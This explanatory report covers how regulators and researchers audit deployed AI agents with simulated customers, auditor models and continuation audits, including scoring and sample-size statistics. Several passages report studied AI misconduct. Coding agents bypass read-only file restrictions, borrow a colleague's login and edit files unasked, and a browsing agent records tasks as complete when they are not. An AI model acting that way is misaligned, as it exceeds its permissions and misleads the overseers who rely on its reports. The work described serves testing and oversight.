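# Testing deployed AI agents with simulated customers, rivals and other counterparties as a regulatory audit method

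## What the method is and how far regulators use it

An auditor can test a business's AI agent by having a program play a customer, rival or bargaining partner and recording what the agent does. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking several actions, such as issuing a refund or setting a price. The program that tests it is often an AI agent too. The method comes from mystery shopping, in which someone poses as an ordinary customer to see how a business treats people. The auditor may be a regulator, a research firm working for one, or the business checking its own product.

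The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, reported in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that businesses already use AI agents to handle service requests, process refunds and coordinate transactions, mostly within narrow limits and often with a hand-over to staff. The CMA holds businesses responsible for how they treat customers, whether they use people or AI systems to deal with them.

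### One refund request, taken apart

Four UK regulators coordinate their work on digital markets through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent in charge of customer service at a large retailer. The agent answers complaints, arranges returns and starts refunds. It can read a customer's purchase history and loyalty status, and within preset spending limits it can apply discounts, issue vouchers or pass the case to a human.

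An auditor buys a kettle from this retailer. A week after delivery, the auditor's program opens a chat, reports that the kettle will not switch on and asks for a refund. UK law gives the buyer of faulty goods 30 days to reject them for a full refund, so the correct response is to grant the request. The agent offers a voucher, then a bigger one when the program asks again. On the third request, it issues the refund.

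The retailer's agent is the target agent, the deployed agent under test. The retailer is the deployer, the business that uses the agent to deal with others. A vendor may well have supplied the agent or the model it runs on. If the vendor's product tends to offer vouchers, other shops that bought it may have the same problem.

In a refund test, the simulated counterparty is the program that asks for the refund. A scripted counterparty makes moves that the auditor has fixed in advance, even when the target's reply means the next one no longer makes sense. An adaptive counterparty, usually a language model, chooses each move based on the target's replies. Scripted chats are easy to compare with one another. An adaptive counterparty can take the conversation where a real customer would, but its runs are harder to compare because no two are quite alike.

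The simulated customer is based on a scenario that specifies the kettle, the fault, the delivery date, what the customer wants and how much she knows about her rights. The order must also exist in the retailer's system, because the target agent looks it up before answering. Either the auditor buys a kettle, or the retailer creates a dummy order and therefore knows that a test is under way.

The record includes the transcript, the timing, any hand-over to staff, and whether the refund reached the card. The refund needs a separate check because an agent can promise one without issuing it. If a member of staff takes over and refuses the refund, that is evidence mainly about the retailer rather than its agent.

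The auditor then applies a scoring rule to the record to get a result. In the kettle case, a rule based only on the final outcome passes the agent because the refund arrived, while a rule against putting obstacles between the customer and her refund fails it. The stricter rule has some support in law: in *Agentic AI and consumers*, the CMA takes the view that an agent which steers, pressures or misleads consumers to their economic harm is probably acting unlawfully. Auditors should set the rule before the first chat, because choosing it after reading the transcripts would let them get either result.

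Finally, the auditor decides what to do next, such as closing the file, running more tests, asking the retailer for documents or opening an investigation. These options require very different amounts of evidence. One odd transcript is enough to justify sending the retailer written questions, but far from enough to justify a fine.

The DRCF's example of an imaginary retailer shows how several regulators can have authority over the same agent, depending on the scenario. If the agent recommends store credit or insurance, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) may be responsible. An automated decision to offer credit or a loyalty discount can involve the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. An agent that searches other retailers' sites for prices might even count as a search engine under the Online Safety Act, which is enforced by Ofcom, the communications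 regulator. An auditor could test the same agent on all of these scenarios through the same chat window.

### How much the auditor can see

In the kettle test the auditor has black-box access, which means she sees only what goes into the system and what comes out. She knows that the agent offered two vouchers before it paid, but not why.

Outside-the-box access would give her records about the system, such as its instructions, logs, training data and the deployer's internal tests. She might find an instruction to try vouchers first, or she might find no such instruction but logs showing that the agent does this to one customer in fifty.

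White-box access would let her examine the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the values the model computes while handling a particular message). The retailer may be unable to grant this access even if it wants to, because a deployer that rents a model from a vendor usually cannot see the weights.

Testing with simulated counterparties appeals to regulators mainly because it needs only black-box access. An auditor can run the test without the deployer's help and, if the test uses real orders, without the deployer's knowledge. Researchers disagree, however, about how much an audit can establish from black-box access alone.

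### What mystery shopping adds to complaints and documents

Regulators already learn about businesses by reading complaints and requesting paperwork, but a mystery shopping study in Zambia shows what these methods can miss. The study is the running example in *Mystery Shopping for Digital Financial Services*, a toolkit for regulators from CGAP, a partnership housed at the World Bank that works on poor people's access to finance. Shoppers tried to open and use digital money accounts through human agents, the shopkeepers and kiosk holders who sign up customers for a provider. Most shoppers registered without showing the necessary identification, and they got around the limits on over-the-counter transactions. Most of the agents who quoted a fee quoted the wrong one. One shopper heard that transfers were free, paid a charge anyway, and could get no explanation from the agents.

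Someone had to go and ask to discover the missing identity checks and the wrong fees. A customer who opens an account without papers has what she wanted and will not report it to the regulator. Reading the provider's manual would not reveal the problem either, because the manual presumably sets out the correct procedure. Wrong fees are more visible, but a customer who has never seen the official tariff cannot tell that the quote was wrong.

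Complaints do work when the loss is obvious and the customer is persistent. Respondents to a DRCF call for views cited *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for bad advice its chatbot gave a passenger. The kettle buyer who takes the first voucher is less likely to go to a tribunal, and she may well think the agent treated her generously.

CGAP gives no figure for "most" in its summary, so the Zambian results are better evidence that mystery shopping can expose such failures than of how common the failures were. Each human agent also had his own habits, so another shopper at another kiosk might have had a different experience. A retailer's AI agent is one system that talks to every customer, so a fault that shows up reliably in tests probably affects a great many of them. A single bad chat may be a fluke, however, because agents built on language models can answer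 the same message differently on different occasions.

CGAP recommends mystery shopping for investigating a particular problem, learning how customers fare after a new service or rule comes in, and measuring compliance over time. Software looks most useful for measuring compliance over time, because a vendor can update a model overnight and change how every shop's agent behaves. A program can very cheaply send the agent the same refund request every week, while sending human shoppers that often would cost a good deal more.

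Much of the procedure for human shoppers carries over to simulated ones. In the toolkit, the regulator and a research firm agree on objectives, choose scenarios, write scripts and questionnaires, train the fieldworkers and check the quality of their work. When the shopper is a program, writing instructions for a model replaces training fieldworkers. It is unclear whether that is easier, and the FCA's experience, described below, suggests some caution.

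### Paired tests and sock puppets

Mystery shopping shows how a business treats one customer. It cannot show whether the business would have treated a different customer better, and discrimination cases turn on exactly that. Fair-housing investigators dealt with this by sending two people to ask about the same flat, matched in income and references but of different race. This is a paired test: two approaches to the same target that differ in one trait only, so that the auditor can trace a difference in treatment to that trait. One pair proves little, since the landlord may simply have been in a worse mood in the afternoon. A gap that persists over many pairs is hard to explain away. (Whether testers who never meant to rent have any standing in court is a separate legal question.)

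Researchers later applied the idea to online platforms. They set up fake user accounts, gave them different ages, locations or browsing habits, and compared what the platform showed to each. This is usually called a sock-puppet audit, after the slang term for a false online identity. The assigned details matter because a platform selects content using the data it has about a user, and a new account has no history.

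The retailer's agent is in the same position. It reads purchase histories and loyalty status, and the DRCF warns that systems which personalise heavily can discriminate unintentionally by tailoring prices or access to what they infer from behaviour. An auditor who suspects that long-standing customers get refunds while new ones get vouchers needs two accounts that match in everything except their history. Someone has to build up that history order by order, or persuade the retailer to create it. Changing a name or a writing style is far cheaper, so cost alone could push an audit towards traits that a tester can type into a chat window, which may not be the ones the agent responds to most.

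### What regulators do today

Among regulators, the CMA comes closest to using this method. It wrote in *AI and collusion* (2026), a blog post of 4 March, that it uses agentic AI "to identify potential infringements of consumer protection law across the economy". A June article by the DRCF (2026) on its members' own use of generative AI reports that the CMA has built agents that "experience" a consumer's journey through a website and capture it, at scale. The agents look for practices such as drip pricing, where a seller advertises a low price and adds compulsory charges on the way to the checkout.

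So the CMA does send out software that behaves like a shopper, but the published accounts describe it as visiting websites. Neither the CMA nor the DRCF describes it as questioning, bargaining with or complaining to a firm's AI agent. The difference matters for evidence because a conversational agent's replies can depend on how the tester behaves. If a checkout page adds a £6 fee at the last step, anyone can photograph it, and the tester's manner doesn't affect it. But if the kettle buyer's program words its complaint badly and gets a voucher, the retailer can argue that the program caused the result.

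The CMA opened investigations into eight businesses, its first under new powers to enforce consumer law directly, and sent advisory letters to 100 more, but it is unclear how much its agents contributed. The DRCF presents these actions as a result of the investment in agentic AI. The CMA mentions them right after its agents but does not say that the agents led to them. Neither body reports how many of the eight cases began with something an agent found, or how often the agents flagged a business that had done nothing wrong. The CMA describes its use of advanced technology as a complement to legal and economic analysis, which fits a tool that produces leads for people to follow up.

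In a short pilot that the DRCF describes, the FCA tried something closer to a simulated customer. It was looking for "sludge", design that wears consumers down, for instance by making a subscription hard to cancel. Staff ordinarily carry out sludge audits by clicking through websites by hand. In the pilot, language models took on consumer personas and completed many such audits quickly. The models needed careful instructions before their output was consistent, they sometimes misread webpages, and people still had to check the results. A reviewer can check a webpage by opening it, but a long chat is harder to repair afterwards if the simulated customer misunderstood an early reply. Here too, the DRCF describes the models as working through websites and does not mention AI agents on the other side.

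Other projects with similar names are less like this method. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said in June that the authority is exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" in its monitoring of wholesale markets. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the plan draws on a billion rows of data a day. An agent that sifts trading data examines what firms have already done, whereas a simulated counterparty gives the target something to respond to. Ofcom's behavioural audits examine online services from the user's side, including how people sign up and report harmful content, but the DRCF does not say that AI carries them out.

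The DRCF foresight paper says regulators "are experimenting with 'monitoring agents' to verify compliance", which could describe this method. It also describes hypothetical agents that alert a human supervisor when a firm's behaviour departs from its declared controls. It does not explain how such an agent would detect this, and the description fits an agent that reads the firm's logs as well as one that poses as a customer. The DRCF also states that the paper is not a guide to its members' current or future policy.

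For now the CMA relies on firms to do the testing. *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, by the law firm Reed Smith, summarises the CMA's guidance that traders should have people regularly review how their agents perform, including on refunds and complaints, and should promptly fix an agent's workflows when the results break the rules. A retailer could meet that expectation by running the kettle test on its own agent. It could also have someone read a sample of old chats, which is cheaper but will miss anything customers haven't asked about.

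The regulators' most recent joint work concerns personal AI agents, which act on behalf of individual users. On 30 October 2026 the four authorities issued a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which covers their current work and how existing law applies to these agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter from the four authorities to ministers, including the Chancellor and the Minister for AI. It reports on their coordinated work and sets out what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market. The DRCF presented neither document as a testing programme.

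Testing a personal agent would reverse the roles in the kettle example. The agent being tested would be the shopper, so the auditor would play the shop, perhaps one with a misleading discount or a paid ranking, and see whether the agent still bought what its user had asked for. The letter also hints at why regulators might want a test they can run by opening an account and shopping, without waiting for firms to come forward. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the letter's complaint that firms' "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

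As of early December 2026, there is no known public example of a UK regulator sending its own AI agent to deal with a firm's AI agent. Authorities in other countries may have tried it. The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence than usual that no UK regulator has done so, because a regulator that wants honest answers from a firm has good reason to keep quiet, and the CMA says its investigatory powers include covert ones. The CMA also says it has built the expertise to investigate algorithmic systems, "including their outcomes, user interactions, and competition implications". A test with a simulated customer would fit that description, but the CMA has not said that it runs one.

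## Building a simulated customer and scoring what the agent does

An auditor who builds a simulated customer starts from a legal duty, and some duties are much easier to test than others. Deciding whether a voucher offer misled someone takes judgement, whereas an auditor can time whether a customer who asked for a person got one within 15 minutes. A California law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 includes that 15-minute figure, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The law is a useful worked example, partly because timing the wait settles less than it might seem to.

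### From the statute to pass and fail conditions

The governor signed the law, AB 1609, on 28 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, both on the telephone and in chat. Its terms can be confusing because "customer service agent" means a human, while the AI system is called a "customer service chatbot".

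When a customer asks for a person, the business must make a "good faith effort" either to connect her to a member of staff within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment, within one business day, at which someone will call or connect with her. Using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that are designed and intended to achieve compliance counts as good faith. A 40-minute wait is therefore not necessarily a violation, because the business may have staffed its phones sensibly and still had unusual delays that morning.

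In a coalition letter about an earlier version of the bill, the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2026), objected that it was unclear how the Attorney General might measure and audit a good faith effort. The objection has some merit because a test measures waiting times, while the evidence of effort is mostly in staffing plans, queue targets and the agent's instructions, which an auditor can see only with outside-the-box access. Earlier drafts let the Attorney General write regulations that might have specified how to measure effort. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), which collects the successive versions, shows that lawmakers dropped that power, along with wording that penalised only a "pattern or practice" of violations. A prosecutor therefore doesn't have to prove a pattern, but would probably want to, because a single slow handover is weak evidence that a business's standards are unreasonable.

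A test gives more direct evidence about two duties in the same law that have no good-faith qualifier. The business must not represent its chatbot as a human, and it must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it offers customer service. If the agent claims to be a person, the business has broken the first rule, however hard it tried to comply. If the agent ignores a typed request for a person, the business may not have broken the second. Customers must be able to ask through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests", and the "or" may mean that a visible button is enough.

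The auditor can now write down what the simulated customer does and what counts as a pass.

| Duty | What the simulated customer does | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple way to ask for a person | Types a plain request, then looks for a button or menu option | Any of these registers as a request | None of them works |
| Good faith effort to connect or book | Waits, with the clock running from the first request | A person joins within 15 minutes, or the agent books a specific time within one business day | Neither happens |
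| Good faith effort to limit later waiting | Stays on after a person has answered | No wait over 15 minutes, and no more than an hour in total | A longer wait |
| No posing as a human | Asks whether it is talking to a person | The agent says it is an AI system | The agent says it is a person |

If an agent fails a test of either of the two good-faith duties, the result is evidence for a prosecutor to follow up. Only the business's records can show whether the business made a good-faith effort.

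Some runs should count as neither a pass nor a fail. The law excuses a business that cannot comply because of an emergency or an IT outage, and the 15-minute limit does not cover requests by email, web contact form or voicemail. If the agent answers a typed request with a link to a contact form, the limit arguably applies because the customer asked in the chat, but the business could reply that the form is the channel for such requests. "Within one business day" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the appointment itself must fall within a day, or that the business has a day to offer one. The first reading seems more natural, but the auditor should ask a lawyer before starting the tests.

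Under the definitions, a "customer" is a natural person who lives in California, according to the address on her account. A program is not a natural person, so its request may create no duty. A prosecutor could still use the result as evidence of how the agent treats real customers, or have a colleague who lives in California make the request from her own account while the program types the messages.

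### The customer and her limits

Suppose the kettle buyer lives in Fresno and bought from a chain large enough for the law to apply. Her kettle and its replacement both broke, so she has no patience for more troubleshooting. The auditor sets up an account with a California address, two real orders, and a phone number that someone will answer, because the only way to check whether a promised call comes is to wait for it.

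The simulated customer has never heard of AB 1609 and doesn't mention it, because few real customers would and because the agent might treat her differently if she made a legal threat. She writes short messages and turns down vouchers. She asks to speak to a person up to four times, then waits until 20 minutes have passed since her first request.

How often the simulated customer asks and how long she stays can decide the result. An agent that transfers people only on their second request will fail if she asks once and pass if she asks four times. If she leaves after ten minutes, the test cannot detect a breach of the 15-minute limit. Many real customers do leave after ten minutes, so a realistic persona may not be a useful one here, and auditors have to choose the persona that lets them answer the legal question.

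The same scenario also yields a paired test if the auditor changes one detail, for example by having the customer write in Spanish.

### Scripts, and what an adaptive customer adds

A scripted version of the Fresno customer needs only a few messages. She reports the dead kettle, asks for a person, and repeats the request if nothing happens. Because every run uses the same words, a change in the results after a vendor's update is probably due to the agent. But if the agent asks for her order number before it will transfer her, a rigid script just repeats that she wants a person, and the agent keeps asking until time runs out. The auditor can add branches for the order number and postcode, but the script will still find only the failures its author thought of.

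An adaptive simulated customer can answer the agent's questions and try different wording. It might discover that the agent transfers people who ask for a "representative" but not people who ask whether someone could call them. It is hard to measure how much this widens the search, but Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*. Their system helps people find failures in conversational shopping agents. One AI component suggests messages to send, another flags possible failures in the replies, and a third drafts a report. The human auditor can use, edit or ignore what these components produce. A fourth component groups the finished reports for the company's reviewers.

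In Park and colleagues' experiment, 71 students each spent 12 minutes attacking a shopping assistant with AI help and 12 minutes without it. With help, the average share of messages that produced a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the average student tried 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5. But as a group, the students covered every kind of attack without help too, so a large enough group of unaided people may search just as widely. The students also decided what counted as a failure, and in the assisted condition they could see the AI's opinion when they did. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increase may therefore come from students being readier to call a response a failure. The shopping assistant was a Gemini 2.5 model that the researchers had instructed to play the role, and no shop had deployed it.

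AI suggestions can also narrow a search. Six students said they were drawn towards the style of the examples they had seen, and one professional reviewer worried that generated prompts "converge upon averages". If an auditor uses the same model to play a thousand adaptive customers, they may all behave like the same fairly articulate person.

The two kinds of customer work well in sequence. An adaptive customer explores, and when it finds a failure, the auditor turns that conversation into a script and runs it many times. The script usually needs a few branches because the target's replies can vary. The four industry practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar. One asked whether she could replay a successful attack after a fix to see whether the fix had worked.

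### Auditor models that play the customer and the shop

The shop in the Fresno test is real, but developers of AI models often have a model simulate both the customer and the shop. The AI company Anthropic released an open-source tool for this, called Petri, in October 2025. In early May 2026, it released version 3.0 and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic wanted other companies and researchers to see the results as neutral.

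In Petri, an auditor model tests a target model, and a judge model scores the transcript. A person writes a "seed", a short description of the situation to create. From the seed, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the auditor invents the user, drafts the target's system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer would normally write) and carries on a conversation over many turns. If the target tries to look up an order, the auditor returns a made-up result, because no order system exists. The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another message.

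Inventing the tools lets the auditor create conditions that she would have to wait for in a live test, such as a busy day at a shop. For the California duty, a seed could specify a 50-minute wait for staff, and the auditor would see whether the target offers an appointment, keeps the customer talking, or promises that someone will be there shortly.

The drawback is that Petri tests a model in an imaginary shop, so it would miss a retailer's own instructions to delay transfers or a fault in its real transfer tool. Anthropic lists seven actions open to the auditor, including writing the system message, creating tools and writing text as if the target had said it. At a retailer's chat window, the auditor can only send a message or end the conversation. Petri's more than 170 built-in seeds also have little to do with consumer law. Developers use them to look for deception, flattery and help with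 harmful requests, although anyone can write new ones.

An add-on called Dish reduces how much of the test setting has to be invented. It runs the target inside the real software of a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code. That software supplies its own instructions and tools, as Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains, and the auditor interacts with the target much as a human user would. A retailer or its vendor could build the same kind of setup for a customer service agent. A regulator would need their help because she doesn't have the software.

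### Starting from a real conversation

Another way to make a test less artificial is to start from a real conversation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) did this for coding agents, which write and edit software for a user. It used 100 sessions from a public dataset of people working with Claude Code. For each session, a model chose a natural place to cut. An auditor model then read everything before the cut and continued as the user for at most three exchanges, keeping the user's tone and project while steering towards a situation in which the agent might overstep. The auditor also wrote the results of the agent's tool calls. Judge models read the real part of the session for context but scored only what the agent did after the cut.

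The researchers tested three models in three situations, with 100 sessions for each combination, for a total of 900 audits. When the user only asked questions, the models still edited files in 6 to 31 of every 100 sessions. When a model's own login failed and a colleague's login was in a nearby file, the models used the colleague's in 1 to 6 of every 100 sessions. When the file they needed to change was read-only, they tried to bypass the restriction in 87 to 94 of every 100 sessions.

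The very high rate for locked files is partly due to an unclear rule, since a coding agent could reasonably mistake a read-only error for a fault to fix. Lim and Neo reran those sessions with a written instruction that read-only files were off limits. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped breaking the rule completely, while Kimi K3 still broke it in 13 of 100 sessions. When a service agent fails to transfer customers, its instructions may also have been unclear, as with the vouchers in the kettle test.

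The low rate for borrowed logins also needs careful interpretation, because in some of those runs the target never came across the colleague's login and so had no chance to misuse it. Similarly, in the handover test, the agent may talk the simulated customer into one more round of troubleshooting, so that she never asks for a person. A careless scoring rule would record that run as a pass because nobody waited more than 15 minutes. It should count as neither a pass nor a fail, and if there are many such runs, the auditor should rewrite the persona.

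An auditor would apply continuation audits to customer service by taking a retailer's old chats and cutting them just before the customer asks for a person. The retailer would need to supply the chats and a copy of the agent that accepts a history it did not take part in. If a different model wrote the earlier replies, as was the case for all three targets in the experiment, the target may detect that it did not write them, which could cause problems. An outsider with only a chat window can still use real customers' wording for the opening messages, which takes less work and probably provides part of the benefit.

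### Running the test and keeping the record

Simulated customers often fail to finish their task. The most detailed figures come from a study of websites, where the program fills in forms and doesn't talk to anyone. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) sent a browsing agent built on GPT-5 to the sites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. California residents have the right to see what these companies hold about them. The agent went through each site's process for requesting that information, without submitting anything, and looked for dark patterns, which are designs that obstruct or mislead users. The average cost was about 52 cents a site.

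The agent's software recorded completion on 95% of the first 100 sites and 89% of the other 356. Sun and colleagues had noticed in pilot runs that this signal was unreliable, because the agent could stop halfway through a form, without pressing "next", and still record a success. They made the agent report specific problems, and the completion rates fell to 87% and 79%, or 81% overall. A simulated customer's report that it reached a person deserves the same suspicion until someone has checked it against the transcript.

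Crashes, timeouts and network faults accounted for 27% of the failures. Security measures such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep software out, accounted for 26%, and the researchers did not try to bypass them. In another 24%, the agent found the form but failed to bring up all its fields. Unreadable formats such as certain PDFs caused 8%, and confusion in the agent's planning caused 5%.

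In the remaining 10%, the agent could not find the request process. These cases are ambiguous because hiding the process is one of the dark patterns the agent was meant to detect. The researchers cautiously counted them as the agent's failures. Similarly, if the Fresno customer finds no way to ask for a person, she may have discovered a violation or overlooked a button, so a human has to check the page.

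A live handover test has a further complication in that it uses up staff time. An auditor who starts 200 chats at once lengthens the very queue she is measuring, and real customers wait behind her programs. Spreading the runs over several weeks avoids this and covers both quiet and busy hours. (How many runs she needs is a question for the next section.)

The record of each run should let somebody else check the result without repeating the test. Sun and colleagues kept screenshots, page code, video and the agent's reasoning, and required the agent to link every dark pattern it reported to a particular path and page element. For a handover to a person, the record must include the time of the first clear request, the time the person joined, and any appointment offered. The auditor also needs some reason to believe that the person was human, since a retailer could pass the chat to another AI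 agent with a human name. A colleague can take over from the simulated customer after the handover and ask whether they are talking to a human.

It is also worth storing the version of everything used in the test, including the auditor's own tools. If failures fall by half between March and June, the retailer may have improved its agent, or the auditor may have switched to a more lenient grader. Practitioners in the shopping-agent study had already begun to think this way, and one described the job as managing the agents that attack systems, where it used to be attacking the systems directly.

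### Scoring, by clock and by model

A program can score much of the California test without AI by subtracting one time from another, and it will do so the same way every time. Other parts require judgement, such as whether "this is hopeless, is anybody there?" counts as asking for a person, or whether saying a colleague will be in touch tomorrow counts as offering a specific appointment. An auditor with thousands of transcripts will want a model to make these judgements, and she then needs to know how often it is wrong.

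Sun and colleagues compared their agent's labels with those of human annotators on the first 100 sites, for eight kinds of dark pattern. Given only definitions, the agent was right 71% of the time, but always answering "absent" would have been right about two-thirds of the time, because most patterns were absent from most sites. Telling the model that it was an auditor of legal compliance lowered accuracy to 64%, because it reported violations that were not there. Worked examples helped most, and with both examples and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy reached 86.7% and 88% of the patterns the agent reported were real.

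Even that figure is probably slightly too high. The researchers took many of the worked examples from the same 100 sites they then used to measure accuracy, although they removed details about individual companies. The figure also excludes sites the agent failed to complete. If those count as misses, the agent produced a correct label in about three cases out of four.

The error rate varied widely by category. The agent scored 97% on unnecessary extra steps but caught only about 40% of the cases in which a site hid information that users needed. It is harder to notice what is missing than what is there, which is a problem for testing the first line of the California table, where the violation is the lack of a way to reach a person.

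Human labels are also imperfect. Sun and colleagues report that the two annotators first labelled 20 sites separately and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussing their differences, they reached 0.74 on another 20 sites, and one of them then labelled the remaining 60 alone. An auditor could use the same procedure. If two lawyers can't agree on whether "a colleague will be in touch tomorrow" is an appointment, the auditor needs to clarify the scoring rule before any model applies it.

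Judges seem to be more reliable when each is asked a narrow question. Lim and Neo gave each judge one thing to look for, and a human annotator checked 30 of the verdicts without seeing them first. The annotator and the judge agreed in all ten cases about borrowed logins and in all eight cases about locked files that the annotator felt able to decide. They agreed in seven of the ten audits in which the user only asked questions. In the other three, the target had edited only comments or documentation, which the annotator allowed but the judge counted as breaking a rule against editing any file. Lim and Neo concluded that the annotator had misread the rule, and they are right about its wording. A court might still excuse such minor breaches, as the annotator did. For example, under the table above, it is a failure if a customer who asks for a person gets one after 15 minutes and 20 seconds,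 but few prosecutors would pursue that case.

The most important feature of that check is that the annotator doesn't know the verdict, as the shopping-agent study shows. In that study, the AI detector flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges. The students counted only 51 of the 310 as successful attacks, yet on the flagged exchanges they recorded the same type of failure as the detector 96% of the time. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. One student told Park and colleagues that with AI help "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". If a regulator has staff approve a model's verdicts, they may therefore do very little checking. It would be better to give reviewers a random sample of transcripts, including passes, with the verdicts removed, and then compare their judgments with the model's.

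### Whether simulated customers behave like people

Even a perfect grader is no use if the simulated customer is implausible. Lim and Neo tested plausibility by showing a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from a real session, and asking which was more realistic. The judge picked the audit 42% of the time. The baseline for comparison is 43% rather than 50%, because that is how often the judge picked the real sessions from which the audits were continued when they were compared with the same set. The artificial continuation therefore barely reduced realism. When Petri's auditor generated the same three situations from scratch, the judge picked its transcripts 29% of the time.

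That is decent evidence that a real opening helps, but it comes from only ten sessions. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also wrote the simulated user's messages, so it might have been less likely to detect patterns typical of its own writing. It did give lower scores to the messages it wrote from scratch, so it must have detected some of them. The simulated user had at most three exchanges in which to make mistakes, whereas the Fresno customer may need a dozen, with no real conversation preceding them.

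Simulated customers can each read like a real person and still be unrepresentative as a group. The set might contain nobody who types in fragments, misunderstands the question or loses her temper in the second message. A direct test would compare how often people and simulated customers succeed with the same agent. None of these three studies did that. Lim and Neo compared transcripts, Park and colleagues compared people with and without AI help, and Sun and colleagues compared an agent's labels with human ones.

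We can at least guess that the handover test overstates how often the agent would transfer real customers successfully. A language model playing a customer will probably write clearly, answer the agent's questions and wait as long as instructed, all of which make a successful transfer more likely. If the agent fails to transfer such a customer, it presumably does no better with real ones, so a failure is fairly reliable evidence of a problem. A pass is weaker evidence, because the agent may understand "I would like to speak to a person" but not "HUMAN" or "ur useless get me someone".

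The auditor can narrow the gap by drawing the customer's wording from real chats or complaints, with each phrasing appearing roughly as often as people use it. She can also have a reader check whether each simulated customer kept to the assigned facts, and discard runs where the customer forgot, for example, which kettle she had bought. Finally, she can pay people to run some of the same scenarios. If the human shoppers reach a member of staff nine times out of ten and the simulated ones six times out of ten, the persona needs fixing before anyone writes to the retailer.

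## How many tests are needed and what the results mean

An auditor who has built the simulated Fresno customer and settled the scoring rule still has to decide how many chats to run and how many failures justify acting. If she runs too few chats, she may accuse a retailer whose agent happened to fail unusually often in them, or clear one whose agent fails one customer in fifty.

### An audit as a hypothesis test

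In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat an audit as a hypothesis test, a procedure for deciding whether the data are strong enough to reject a starting assumption, called the null hypothesis. They define compliance as keeping a chosen quantity at or below zero. For the handover duty, this could be the agent's failure rate minus the highest rate the auditor will tolerate. For discrimination, it could be the gap between two groups minus a tolerated gap. For a pricing agent, it could be a measure of regret, which the next section explains. The California law gives no tolerated failure rate, so the auditor has to choose one and defend it.

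The null hypothesis sets the burden of proof, as a legal presumption does. If the auditor presumes that the agent complies, she has to prove otherwise, and the retailer has no reason to hand over data that might help her. If she presumes that it does not comply, the retailer has to prove that it does, which gives it a strong reason to share its data. A prosecutor normally has to start from the first presumption, but a regulator that approves products before sale could adopt the second. The choice matters most when there is little evidence. After only ten chats with no violations, the retailer would be cleared by default under the first presumption but would not yet be approved under the second.

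New York City's rules on hiring software require enough data for a "statistically significant" bias audit but do not name the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur point out that significance applies only to rejecting the null. If the null is that the software is fair, and it is fair, an employer could collect data for years without reaching a significant result.

The auditor can wrongly flag an agent that complies or miss one that doesn't. The false positive rate is the chance of the first error, and the true positive rate is the chance that she flags an agent that doesn't comply. If a compliant retailer's agent fails 1% of handover requests and an offender's fails 5%, both rates depend on the number of chats and the threshold for flagging an agent.

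| Chats | Flag the retailer at | Chance of flagging a compliant retailer | Chance of flagging an offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 or more failures | 7.9% | 88% |
| 100 | 4 or more failures | 1.8% | 74% |
| 200 | 5 or more failures | 5.2% | 97% |

With 100 chats, requiring more failures before flagging a retailer protects innocent retailers but misses more offenders. Running 200 chats and flagging at five failures reduces both errors compared with the first row. Real retailers' failure rates will not all be 1% or 5%. A retailer whose agent fails in 2.5% of chats would be flagged in a little over half of these 200-chat audits, so two careful auditors could easily disagree about it.

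### What a clean result shows

Suppose the agent passes all 300 chats. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This means that the method sets the limit too low in at most one audit in twenty, not that there is a 95% probability that this retailer's rate is below 1%. When there are no failures, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of tests, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

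Detecting rarer failures takes far more tests. If the agent fails one customer in a thousand, a test of 300 chats will miss the problem about three times out of four. It takes 2,995 chats to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) reaches the same figure for software that reads financial documents, and warns against treating it as a universal sample size. For the handover test, where the customer waits up to 20 minutes, 3,000 chats could mean 1,000 hours of waiting and 3,000 interruptions for the retailer's staff. That much testing seems excessive for detecting late handovers, but might be justified for finding out whether the agent sometimes gives out another customer's address.

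A clean result is also weaker evidence about rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of evidence by how much more likely a result is under one failure rate than under another. A run of 520 clean tests is about 14 times more likely if the failure rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%. But it is only 1.3 times more likely if the rate is one in 2,000 than if it is one in 1,000, which is hardly evidence at all.

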